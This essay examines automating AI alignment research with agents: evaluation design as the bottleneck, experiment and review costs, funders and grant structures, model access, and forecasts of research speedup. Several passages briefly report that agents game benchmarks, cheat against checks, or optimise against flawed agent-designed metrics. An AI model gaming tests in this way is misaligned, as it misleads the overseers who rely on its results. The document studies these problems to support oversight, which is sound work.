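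The argument for diversity works best for choosing between methods on a task with a reliable score, where the evaluator rejects bad ideas cheaply. Without a score, an expert has to check the results, and at $300 per check, a hundred varied but mostly poor results would cost $30,000. Trying varied ideas also doesn't show whether the score is worth raising. In the weak-to-strong experiment, people had decided that before the agents started.

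### Designing evaluations becomes the scarce work

Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations, which means finding data, models and metrics on which agents can make progress without merely learning the quirks of the test. One reason is that a poor set of benchmarks can waste all 160 attempts in a run, while a poor method wastes only one.

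The work also has to be repeated. Chen and colleagues used a benchmark only if the untrained model scored between 0.05 and 0.9, because a model that scores higher has little room to improve and one that scores lower may lack the ability to do the task. As models improve, they score too high on the existing benchmarks, and someone has to find harder ones.

Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, draws out what this means for priorities. The essay, published by the research group Forethought, divides the field as follows:

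- Empirical research designs and runs experiments for a given idea of what alignment means.
- Conceptual research tries to improve that idea, including how to measure alignment and how to achieve it.
- Direct alignment work makes a particular AI system more aligned, for example by auditing its training data or supervising it during training.

Under this division, the August search for methods that reduce deception is mostly empirical research, and the attempt to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 is closer to direct alignment work. Cotton-Barratt classifies benchmark design as conceptual research, even though empirical researchers usually do it and often find it the hardest part of their work. Agents could automate the rest of empirical research without automating benchmark design, and there is no clear signal for whether a new benchmark measures the right thing.

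Cotton-Barratt sees little need to speed up the automation of empirical alignment research. This research requires almost the same abilities as research on making AI more capable, so companies seem likely to automate it anyway. Cotton-Barratt would rather invest in work that becomes more valuable when experiments are cheap, especially specifying what they should measure. Cotton-Barratt also favours helping to automate conceptual research, by collecting training data or building benchmarks for it, but warns that this could contribute to dangerous technologies. *TASTE* is an early example of such a benchmark.

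This seems right as long as agents can't design good evaluations. If they learn to, people's time will become less of a limit, but the evaluations may be harder to trust. Bowkis and colleagues warn that metrics designed by agents are more likely than human ones to contain flaws that people don't notice. Every method that agents optimize against such a metric would inherit the flaw.

### Whether measurable problems crowd out the rest

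Cheap experiments could also draw researchers away from questions that no benchmark can answer. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) connects this to the McNamara fallacy, in which institutions measure what is easy to measure and come to treat the rest as unimportant. It cites a study of 41.3 million papers as evidence that AI tools speed up established fields while narrowing the range of questions researchers ask.

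Alignment research may already have had this problem without agents. *Desiderata of good problems to hand off to AIs* gives the example of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour by its internal workings. Some methods could account for 40–60% of a behaviour by one measure. That was enough for interesting papers, but safety might depend on understanding more than 99%. The results weren't wrong, and more of them would have looked like progress. The essay also argues that researchers already favour problems whose value is easy to explain to AI companies.

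The run-or-skip rule doesn't favour measurable problems. A 5% chance of an answer worth $1 million justifies spending up to $50,000, even if most of that goes on expert judgment. But a team may enter a low value for an answer because it can't measure that value. Bowkis and colleagues list dividing resources between research directions as one of the hard-to-supervise tasks, so a team that gets the balance wrong may not notice.

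Wen and colleagues expect that delegating well-specified problems to automated researchers will free people for the "vaguer, riskier bets that most need human judgment". In *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), Joe Carlsmith accepts that conceptual work is harder to evaluate than ordinary science, but thinks automated empirical researchers could do a great deal of testing that would help automate the rest of alignment research.

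Delegating experiments to agents saves less time than it seems to if people then have more results to check. Suppose a researcher hands over 30 hours of experiments a week, and the agents produce so many promising results that checking them takes 25 hours. That leaves only five hours for the vaguer questions. The team would have to limit how many results it checks, or set aside time for those questions before the agents start.

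More time doesn't guarantee progress. Leike reports that Anthropic focused its research on supervising hard, fuzzy tasks for a good part of 2025 without making much progress, and that the team doesn't really know why. Leike is more hopeful about turning other questions into measurable ones. Researchers could write a rubric, let agents optimize against it and revise it until it is hard to exploit. This would let agents work on some of those questions, though each revision would need the same scarce human judgment.

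### What laboratories have changed so far

There is little published evidence of changed priorities. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists a Google DeepMind team for automated alignment research, so at least one large laboratory besides Anthropic has assigned people to it. After the August experiment, Anthropic said it would work on measuring subtle failures, study automated alignment training on production-grade models and run more comprehensive analyses. The plan to measure subtle failures fits Cotton-Barratt's advice. The work on production-grade models is mainly direct alignment work.

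Leike describes an informal poll from around November 2025 in which alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their headcount to keep their AI assistants and coding tools. This suggests they found the tools very useful, but we can't tell from the poll what their staff did with the time saved.

Companies don't appear to have let agents choose research questions. Kanke cites a METR assessment of four leading AI companies, covering February and March 2026, which found no sign that people at any of them had left research agendas or budgets to agents. A laboratory would have to publish how its researchers divided their time before and after delegating work to agents to show whether delegation is freeing them for work that is hard to supervise.

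### What a failed experiment is worth

Most long shots fail, so a team that runs many of them will mainly produce negative results. These have some value if the team records them. With *W* as the value of a recorded failure, the rule becomes

*pV* + (1 − *p*)*W* > *c*

If an experiment has a total cost of $40 and a 1% chance of producing a finding worth $2,000, the expected value of the finding is $20, so the team should skip it. If a recorded failure is worth $25, the total expected value rises to about $45 and the experiment is worth running.

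Wen and colleagues expect agents' records to be useful because agents record every failed attempt by default, while people usually publish what worked and leave out the promising ideas that didn't. Other researchers can search these records to avoid repeating failures, and developers can use them to train future agents.

Not repeating a $10 experiment saves each team at most $10, and finding and reading the old record may cost as much. The saving is much larger when each attempt takes a week of processor time. Records of cheap failed experiments are probably more valuable in bulk, as data for models that predict which experiments will work.

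This only works if the records include failures. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) models what happens if using AI makes researchers more likely to leave negative results unpublished. In the model, some AI use improves a field's knowledge because more studies average out random errors, but too much AI use makes that knowledge worse. The best share of AI use is lower in mature fields, and lower still when more negative results go unpublished.

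The model's illustrative suppression rate, the share of failures that go unpublished, is 85%. Suppose 20 teams test a method that doesn't work and one gets a positive result by luck. At that rate, only about three of the 19 failures would be published alongside the one success. A reader would then see one success in about four results and might spend money following up the method.

The August experiment avoided part of this problem because each agent wrote its short paper before training began, so the write-ups of the 1,601 methods include the failures. Publishing only the successful methods would discard information that the team had already spent compute to obtain.

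## How funders pay for agent-run safety research

An AI company can give its safety researchers agents and processors it already has. Researchers elsewhere have to raise money, and often have to divide it between people and compute before they know what the agents will produce. A poor split can leave a team with thousands of results and nobody to check them, or with experts who have too little compute to test their ideas.

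### Where the money comes from

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest source of funding. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. It has also encouraged its strongest grantees to plan for larger compute budgets and higher salaries.

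The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists eleven funders, whose combined giving was about $540 million in 2025 and is expected to reach nearly $1.8 billion in 2026. Many of the figures are best guesses, and some money is counted twice because one funder passes it to another. Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of the 2026 total. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, gave nothing to AI safety in 2025 and might give $250 million in 2026.

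Governments contribute less. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* describes the institute's fund, which awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and some recipients could also get cloud computing and API credits. The institute shortlisted 101 of more than 800 applications. It is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026.

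Fellowships show most clearly how the split between spending on people and spending on compute is changing. MATS, a nonprofit that trains safety researchers, offered its summer 2026 fellows a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for compute over twelve weeks. The table lists the higher amounts for autumn 2026 and winter 2027. Anthropic pays the outside researchers in its Fellows Program $3,850 a week, or about $200,000 a year.

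| Fellowship | Stipend per month | Compute per month | Compute as share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2026 | $5,400 | $4,300 | 44% |
| Anthropic Fellows, from May 2026 | $16,700 | $15,000 | 47% |
| MATS, autumn 2026 | $5,000 | $8,000 | 62% |
| MATS, winter 2027, technical tracks | $6,400 | up to $16,000 | up to 71% |

The shares leave out housing, meals and mentors' time, so compute is a smaller part of the full cost. Even so, the compute budget for a technical MATS fellow has nearly quadrupled in three cohorts, while the stipend has risen by less than a fifth.

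The Anthropic programme also provides a rough estimate of what human research costs. Four months of stipend and compute cost about $127,000 per fellow. Anthropic reports that over 65% of its fellows have published work from their fellowship, and an earlier notice put the share at over 80% for previous cohorts. That works out to between $158,000 and $195,000 per fellow who published. This is only a loose benchmark for agents to beat, because a publication isn't necessarily a finding and fellows may share papers.

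### Grants for automated research

The largest grant so far for automating alignment research went to Resolution, a new nonprofit led by Geoffrey Irving, previously chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base grant of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on how well hiring goes and how much compute Resolution needs. The money will pay for tokens, processors for small and medium-sized experiments, and salaries well above what nonprofits usually pay.

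If the base lasted two years and covered an average of 40 staff at $500,000 each per year, salaries would take $40 million. The remaining $68 million would come to $850,000 per person per year for compute, security, operations and regranting. A technical MATS fellow gets at most $192,000 a year for compute. The two years and the staff costs are invented, but they give a rough idea of how much more compute per researcher a grant of this size could provide.

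Resolution's main argument for spending so much on tokens is that theory makes results easier to filter. If a proof and an experiment both support a claim, the claim is less likely to be false than if only one did, so people can supervise more agents at once. Resolution accepts that its proofs will describe simplified systems and that it may not automate the work in time. It also expects to need human research taste and plans to hire for it.

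*There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety*, an essay by a member of the safety organisation Apollo Research, urges funders to reward projects that could turn $100 million or more of compute or API budget into safety work. It suggests spending $1 billion to $50 billion a year across the field over the next two to three years.

Whether a project can use $100 million depends on the size of its experiments. At $10 per attempt, the money would buy ten million attempts. If one in ten needed a two-hour expert check, the checks would take two million hours, a year's work for about 1,000 researchers, and cost another $300 million. The week-long August runs on larger models cost an estimated $56,500 each, so the same money would buy roughly 1,770 of them, which a far smaller staff could review. A $100 million grant for small experiments therefore makes sense only if checking gets much cheaper.

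Smaller funds support the research tools. Foresight Institute, a science nonprofit, has offered around $5 million a year in AI safety grants, including for open-source research agents. It lists a past project to automate at least one part of the safety research pipeline.

### Budgets that can run out in a week

Salaries for a team of five cost about the same each month, but agents can spend a year's inference budget in days. A grant that mostly pays for compute therefore needs spending limits and someone to monitor spending.

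A theft from METR shows how quickly compute credits can be spent. In March 2026, attackers stole a key to METR's account for public models and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. A researcher at $150 an hour would have cost $18,000 in that time. METR (2026) explains that the theft went unnoticed for so long partly because METR was used to heavy token use and error messages. The developer had also provided the credits for free, so there was no bill to limit the spending, and METR could not set a cap on that key. An agent stuck in a loop could waste money in the same way.

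A project's compute needs are also harder to predict. The team may want to stop if the first experiments fail, or to have ten times the budget at once if they work. Resolution's conditional $52 million allows for this. Funders can also pay for compute separately. Epoch AI's *Support us* lists a $600,000 grant from Coefficient Giving in July 2026 for Epoch's compute budget, three months before a general grant of $22.7 million.

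The funder Coefficient Giving reports that staff time is the main limit on how much it can do. Larger compute budgets let it give more money per decision, but someone still has to judge whether the agents' results justify the next payment.

### What one researcher's salary could buy

Suppose that a researcher costs $300,000 a year, which is 2,000 hours at $150. At the prices used for the August experiment, the same money could buy any one of these:

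| Spent entirely on | Assumed price | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| A researcher's time | $150 an hour | 2,000 hours |
| Inference | $4 per agent-hour | 75,000 agent-hours |
| Experiment compute | $4 per processor-hour | 75,000 processor-hours |
| Expert reviews, one day each | $1,200 | 250 reviews |

The 75,000 agent-hours would keep eight or nine agents running for a year, but without processors for experiments or anyone to check the results.

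Suppose a funder wants to find training methods that address as many alignment failures as possible. For each failure, a run of agents costs $1,560, ten hours of a person's work on benchmarks costs $1,500, and a day of expert review of the best method costs $1,200. The total per failure is $4,260, so $300,000 covers 70 failures. Across all 70, human work takes 1,260 hours and accounts for 63% of the spending.

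If the team spent nothing on people, it could work only on failures that already had benchmarks, such as the ten from August. It could afford about 19 runs on each, or roughly 3,000 attempts. By the best-of-*n* formula, the expected best result would be about a third higher than from a single run, but nobody would have reviewed it. If the team spent nothing on agents and paid for five human ideas per failure at $1,200 each, the money would cover 34 failures.

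The mixed budget does best, although its figure of 70 failures is optimistic because that many may not have enough good benchmarks. If preparing each failure took 40 hours instead of 10, the mixed budget would cover only 34, and 82% of the money would go to people. The human-only budget would cover 22.

Five week-long runs on large models would use $282,500 of a $300,000 budget, leaving $17,500, or 117 hours of a person's time at $150 an hour. People still matter in this work because a wasted run is so expensive. At $56,500 per run, a researcher could spend 375 hours finding a flaw that would have wasted one and still roughly break even.

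### Paying for people, compute, results or tools

**Grants per person** fund promising researchers, who can change direction without asking the funder. This suits early work, where EA Funds expects most grants to yield little and an occasional success to make up for the rest. But a standard compute budget fits few projects. One fellow's agents may be able to use ten times the budget, while another fellow needs a month to think and leaves most of it unspent. A funder that measures growth by the number of people hired may also add researchers when a larger compute budget would have achieved more.

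Compute pools help researchers who already have salaries, such as academics. CAIS's *Compute Cluster* offers free use of 80 A100 processors. Tech.eu's *UK's AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025) reports £5 million in Amazon cloud credits for the Alignment Project. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* combines compute with grants and office space in San Francisco and Berlin.

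A pool of 80 processors running all year provides about 700,000 processor-hours. The ten main August runs together would have needed only about 1,600, though on faster chips. But each week-long run on a larger model used 96 H100s, more than the pool has. A pool therefore supports many small experiments but may be no use for a single large one. Free compute also gives researchers little reason to stop a weak project, and it doesn't pay anyone to check the results.

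A funder that pays only for verified results pays nothing for failures. Open Philanthropy gave $75,000 to a contest for ideas on designing AI systems that don't resist shutdown, according to Longterm Wiki's *AI Alignment Awards*. METR paid a bounty to a security researcher who reported a vulnerability in its systems. Vulnerabilities are ideal for this kind of payment because anyone can test whether a reported one exists.

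Paying per finding is harder when agents are cheap to run. Suppose a funder offers $20,000 per finding and an attempt costs $10. Entering is worthwhile for anyone with a better than 1 in 2,000 chance of winning. If the typical entry had only that chance, the funder would have to check about 2,000 entries for each finding, which would cost $600,000 at $300 per entry. A $300 deposit, refunded to winners, would raise the break-even chance to about 1.5%, but it would exclude people who couldn't afford to lose it on top of paying for their own failed experiments. Deposits don't help on hard-to-supervise tasks, because the judges may pay for an error that looks like a finding.

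Shared evaluation tools spread the cost of preparation. If twenty teams use a benchmark that cost $10,000, each team's share is $500. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the open-source release of Hawk, its platform for running large-scale evaluations. Others, including at least one government unit, can use Hawk instead of building their own platform. Each team would prefer someone else to pay for such tools, so without a funder there will probably be too few.

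However, a flaw in a shared benchmark affects everyone who uses it, and a popular benchmark becomes less informative as teams optimise against it, so funders have to keep paying for new tests. They should also consider who else pays for a benchmark. For example, Epoch AI developed the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath in partnership with OpenAI, whose models are then tested on it.

Shared evaluations seem to be the best thing to fund first for agent-run research on measurable failures, because every project funded later can use them. Prizes work when results take little time or money to check, and grants to people are better suited to questions that nobody yet knows how to score.

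### Unequal access to models

Companies run their own models at cost, while outsiders pay list prices. If the list price is twice the cost of running a model, a company would save about $34,000 of the roughly $67,000 spent on inference in the 70-failure budget above, or 11% of the total budget. The saving would approach half for a project that spends nearly everything on tokens.

Access to the newest models may matter more than the price. On TasteVal, Claude Opus 5.5 used experiment compute about 2.7 times as efficiently as Opus 4.8. If a company has a similarly improved model before release, outsiders need far more experiments to keep up, and money alone can't make up the difference. Resolution expects some frontier models to stay unavailable to the public long after they are developed. It thinks companies may refuse to share them with groups that lack strong security, and may sometimes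 not be free to share them with anyone. One reason it gives for building a large organisation is to spread the cost of that security over many projects.

A technical MATS fellow can use up to $16,000 of compute a month, or about $530 a day, for all purposes. By August, the median member of OpenAI's research organisation was using more than that for inference alone.

Companies reduce these gaps by donating credits. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's training service, to support safety research on open-weight models. Some recipients depend little on such gifts. MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists about $20.9 million in cash donations in 2025, along with Google credits worth an estimated $100,000 and a gift from Thinking Machines with no stated value.

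METR's position is more awkward because it assesses the companies that help it. It refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies, but the companies have provided it with tokens for its evaluations, research and engineering. In *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, an appeal for donations to METR, Barnes says that METR had not accepted payment from these companies for evaluations but acknowledges that free access creates a conflicting incentive. Researchers who know they could lose their tokens over a harsh report might soften it even without a threat or request from the company.

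METR could probably pay for some of its token use itself. It raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. The $600,000 in stolen credits and the $400,000 in credits for its investigation at OpenAI are each less than 1% of that, though they are only two items in its token use. METR would also still need permission from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to use the unreleased models that it studied for its risk report.

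An intermediary can weaken the link between a company's gift and a particular researcher. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced $7.5 million for the Alignment Project, about a fifth of the fund's total, and the UK institute ran the selection. A researcher funded this way risks less by criticising OpenAI than one who receives credits from it directly. The fund could still lose the money if OpenAI chose not to renew it.

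### Spending now or waiting

The argument for waiting is that prices are falling. If the cost of a fixed capability falls five- to tenfold in a year, as Epoch AI estimates, the $67,000 of inference in the 70-failure budget would cost $7,000 to $13,000 next year, cutting the total by 18–20%. If inference made up 90% of a budget, waiting a year would save 72–81% of it.

So a funder should wait if having the results a year earlier is worth less than the saving. That may be true of a huge search for slightly better training methods on small models. It is less likely for a project that consists mostly of human work, since waiting doesn't make experts cheaper, and AI companies' rising pay may make them more expensive.

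Coefficient Giving argues that money now is worth more than money in two years because organisations need time to hire, expand and plan. It also thinks transformative AI may arrive within the next few years, in which case some results would come too late to use. Teams that start now also learn how their agents cheat and which checks catch it. The evaluations they build will be available when cheaper agents arrive, though some will become too easy as models improve.

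*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a related choice, in which an AI company divides its compute between capability research, safety research and customers. When the extra safety compute comes from customers, using more of it early is better in the model's baseline. Committing compute before anyone knows how well safety research works does little harm, unless that research also advances capabilities. In one case, using safety compute early cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. The drop comes from the amount of safety research as well as its timing, and it depends on assumptions about how much safety compute can achieve. The model describes a company, not a charity deciding when to make grants.

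The supply of future money also matters to a charity. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) estimated in September that new giving could reach $40 billion a year, depending on two stock listings. If even a small part of that arrives, funding will be less scarce and each later dollar will probably achieve less, which favours spending now.

A crash in the value of AI companies could also shrink many grants at once, because several major safety funders may have much of their wealth in AI. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Austin Chen (2026) asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One respondent reported a 10% estimate from Claude and would have guessed higher. Another thought a crash might not matter much, because safety funding would be worth less if AI had stalled.

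These arguments apply to some parts of a budget more than others. Hiring, evaluations and small pilot runs take time or make later work cheaper, so they are worth paying for now. A large search that isn't urgent can wait for cheaper tokens. A funder can do both with one grant by paying for people and pilots immediately and releasing the rest of the compute money once the pilots' results also hold on a held-out benchmark.

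## From cheaper findings to forecasts of faster alignment research

On the TasteVal tasks, an expert's attempt cost about thirty times as much as the best agent's. Making one part of research that much cheaper would speed up the whole field by a much smaller factor, so a developer may not be able to solve its safety problems quickly by buying more tokens. The same agents also speed up the research that makes AI more capable.

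### From thirty times cheaper to 2.4 times faster

Amdahl's law, which earlier gave the limit on what parallel agents can save, also applies to a field. If a share *s* of the work becomes *k* times faster and the rest doesn't change, then

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

Suppose a project takes 100 days, 60 of them spent running experiments and 40 spent choosing the question, designing the tests and judging the results. If the experiments run 30 times as fast, they take two days instead of 60. The project then takes 42 days, so it goes about 2.4 times as fast.

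| Share of the work that gets faster | Overall speedup if that share is 30 times faster | Overall speedup if it takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 60% | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| 95% | 12.2 | 20.0 |

Once agents do 60% of the work 30 times faster, speeding them up further hardly increases the overall speed, but extending them to 80% of the work nearly doubles it. By the same formula, if the work that takes up 60% of a budget becomes 30 times cheaper, the same funds buy 2.4 times as much research.

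Even the factor of 30 overstates the speedup, because it compares costs. In processor time, Claude Opus 5.5 was only 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert. If 60% of the work goes 2.3 times faster, the whole project goes only 1.5 times faster. A team can spend the money it saves on more agents, but each agent added to the same problem contributes less than the one before.

Speedups are also hard to infer from activity because researchers can rearrange their work when part of it becomes faster. Kwa, a researcher at METR, gives an example from software. If coding takes half of engineers' time and the other half is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can at most double the amount of code they write. A company that writes ten times as much code has either loosened the bottleneck or started writing less valuable code. A rise in the number of alignment experiments could likewise reflect either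 change.

### How far labour can replace experiment compute

Amdahl's law treats the slow part of the work as fixed. But researchers with more time can sometimes need fewer experiments, for example because they think harder about which ones to run. The speedup from cheap labour depends on how far that labour can replace experiments.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple model that gives labour and experiment compute equal weight, with progress proportional to the square root of each. Thirty times as much labour with the same compute therefore produces about 5.5 (√30) times as much progress. Economists describe other cases by the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. The table gives both inputs equal weight and holds compute fixed.

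| How easily labour replaces compute | Progress with 30 times the labour |
|---|---|
| Not at all (elasticity 0) | 1.0 |
| With difficulty (elasticity 0.5) | 1.9 |
| Fairly easily (elasticity 1, as in Cotra's model) | 5.5 |
| Perfectly | 15.5 |

Amdahl's law also gives 1.9 when half the work becomes 30 times faster. Nobody has measured the elasticity for alignment research, and it probably varies with the size of the experiments. A team that trains two-billion-parameter models for half an hour can easily buy more processors, so compute hardly limits its work. In the week-long runs on larger models, processors were about six sevenths of the estimated cost, so free labour would have saved little.

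One way to substitute labour for compute is to predict a result instead of running the experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this by asking models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from four TasteVal tasks, given each experiment's description and the results of earlier ones. The best models have closed about half the gap in accuracy between simply guessing that the score will be the same as last time and the limit set by random variation between runs. If the trend continues, models will close 90% of the gap around October 2030. This suggests that research agents will need a lot of compute for several more years, even on tasks with a clear score.

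### What a paused developer could buy

In 2023, a staff member of Open Philanthropy calculated far larger numbers than 2.4 or 5.5. The calculation assumes that a developer some months ahead of its competitors stops making its models more capable and uses its computers to run copies of them on alignment research. The aim was to estimate how much research the developer could do in each month of its lead.

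The developer trained its model for a year on a quarter of the AI chips that existed in early 2023. The same chips can run enough copies of the model to produce about 20 million tokens per second. The calculation's author assumes that 100 tokens contribute as much to alignment as one second of a human researcher's work, but admits to having more or less made up that number. On that assumption, the developer gets the equivalent of 200,000 seconds of human research every second.

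The calculation then splits the 100 tokens into ten parallel streams of ten tokens each. At 50 tokens per second, each stream takes a fifth of a second, so a simulated researcher thinks five times as fast as a person. It also works 24 hours a day instead of eight, so it does 15 months of work in a calendar month. Ten streams at 50 tokens per second use 500 tokens per second, so 20 million tokens per second support 40,000 such researchers. The published answer is 15,000, apparently because the calculation includes the longer working day in the researchers' speed but not in their number.

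The 2026 experiments allow a rough check of the made-up number. In the August study by Chen and colleagues, agents took 43 agent-hours on average to match the best of about five human ideas, which had taken people up to 40 hours. An agent-hour did about as much as a researcher-hour, so an agent writing 50 tokens per second without a break would use about 50 tokens per second of researcher work. On TasteVal, $182 of inference produced a result at least as good as one that took the median expert 67 hours. At an assumed average price of $5 per million tokens, that is about 150 tokens per second of expert work.

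100 tokens was a good guess for tasks that can be scored automatically, but no evidence supports it for open-ended questions. The two agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested spent about $2,300 on inference, and experts rejected both of the papers they produced.

The other assumptions have proved less accurate. The calculation spends all the compute on tokens and leaves none for experiments. A quarter of the world's chips in early 2023 was equivalent to roughly a million H100s, or five for each of the 200,000 seconds of research produced per second. In the August runs on larger models, each agent had eight more H100s for its experiments. If the paused developer did research of that kind, it would need 13 H100s instead of five for the same output, and its compute would support about 15,000 researchers instead of 40,000. With experiments as small as those in the main August runs, it would support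 about 36,000.

Experiments also limit the speed of each researcher. An agent that thinks five times as fast still has to wait half an hour for a half-hour training run. If a researcher spends half the working day waiting for experiments, then by Amdahl's law the agent would do the same work only 1.7 times as fast. Including the longer day, each agent would do five months of work per calendar month instead of 15.

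Checking is the tightest limit. The 40,000 researchers would do the equivalent of 144 million hours of work a month. If a result that took 40 hours of work takes four hours to check, 100 people each spending 160 hours a month on checking could cover about 0.1% of the output. The developer would have to rely on automatic scores or other agents for nearly everything else.

The calculation is still useful because it shows that if a developer paused, it would have far more research labour than it could use, but would run short of experiments, trustworthy judgments and time. Its author also pointed out that human supervision would be limited, and that someone could steal the model and immediately end the developer's lead.

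### What the measurements of speed cover

Most of the evidence on how much AI is speeding up research comes from work on capabilities. The most detailed source is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

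The main published evidence is a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

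Outsiders can't check much of this because, as METR discloses, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. That analysis is the most important missing part for anyone trying to apply Amdahl's law.

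Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, estimates how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. Capabilities depend on both algorithms and training compute, so if better algorithms alone caused the doubling, they would have to improve about two to three times as fast as before. Under the square-root rule, that takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Since ideas get harder to find as progress speeds up, Cotra puts the figure today at perhaps 10.

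Anthropic's staff informally report a 12-fold gain, close to Cotra's estimate, but self-reports are weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) criticized an Anthropic risk report's use of an earlier staff survey, partly because METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

If alignment research depends on experiment compute to the same degree as the research in Cotra's estimate, making alignment researchers ten times as productive would speed up the field only about threefold.

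Another measurement is METR's time horizon, which Ord's argument about costs also relied on. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that it doubles about every 3.6 months and has reached up to 27 hours of human work for public models on new, harder tasks. These tasks mostly involve software and have checkable answers. The trend is more reliable than the 27-hour figure. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

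METR's November report also included tasks that depend on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), in one of them models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful. Of these measurements, this task is the closest to the scarce part of alignment research. But the best models, such as Opus 5.5, have improved at it from "clearly below the bar" a year ago to "borderline above the bar" now.

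In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. It measures Claude's share of the work rather than how much faster the work went. If Claude had taken over 26% of a fixed amount of work and done it instantly, the work as a whole would have gone 1.35 times as fast. But agents also do work that nobody would have done without them, so the 26% may include many cheap experiments of little value.

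| Measurement | What it tracks | Does it cover safety research? |
|---|---|---|
| METR's assessment of Anthropic | Growth in capabilities on well-specified tasks | No |
| METR's time horizon | Length of mostly software tasks | No |
| METR's evaluation-design task | Whether model-designed tests are useful | Partly |
| Anthropic's 26% | Share of research and development that Claude leads | No separate figure |
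| TasteVal | Compute needed to match experts | Partly, with a task on resisting adversarial prompts |
| The August study | Time and money needed to match human ideas | Yes, but at only one date |

None of these measures the speed of safety research over time. Repeating the August study with each new generation of models, on the same failures and benchmarks, could do so, but only for the part of the field that has benchmarks.

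### Forecasts that moved in three months

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, forecasts when AI will take over AI research. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had moved only slightly earlier. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. AI reaches this level roughly when a company would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI.

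In November, after METR's assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this would probably happen in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They estimate that AI alone is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which is what METR's figures give if AI accounts for 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model gave a chance below 4% of this much acceleration by November.

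The group's new estimates come from several methods. Extending the recent trend in research taste gives July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's data on automation gives late 2027, and extending staff reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to simulations that match the 1.7, gives February 2027. Most of these methods depend on data from one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. If Anthropic's acceleration turned out to be 1.3 instead of 1.9, several of the dates would move together.

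Jaffe and Sherburn had put their own data into the group's August model a month earlier. One of the model's inputs is how much general capability has to rise for research taste to double. Kokotajlo's settings put this at about 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, while on TasteVal it has been 4.6 since December 2025. Changing only this input moved the model's median date for the arrival of superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028 and raised the chance that it arrives before 2030 from 46% to 69%.

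They call these results "naive extrapolations, not forecasts". The substitution assumes that skills TasteVal doesn't measure, such as choosing which problem to work on, improve as quickly as the ones it does. It also uses the fast trend in compute efficiency rather than the much slower trend in final scores. The August model is now out of date, so 2028.9 should not be treated as a separate current estimate to compare with the November forecasts.

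Another reason for doubt is that the models' progress has come from tuning and combining known techniques. A model labelled 540 of the agents' final submissions and found no newly invented components. About 1,600 further experiments from the best runs also had none. If continued progress needs inventions, the trend could slow. But the human experts' submissions had none either, so the comparison doesn't show that agents are less inventive than people on these tasks.

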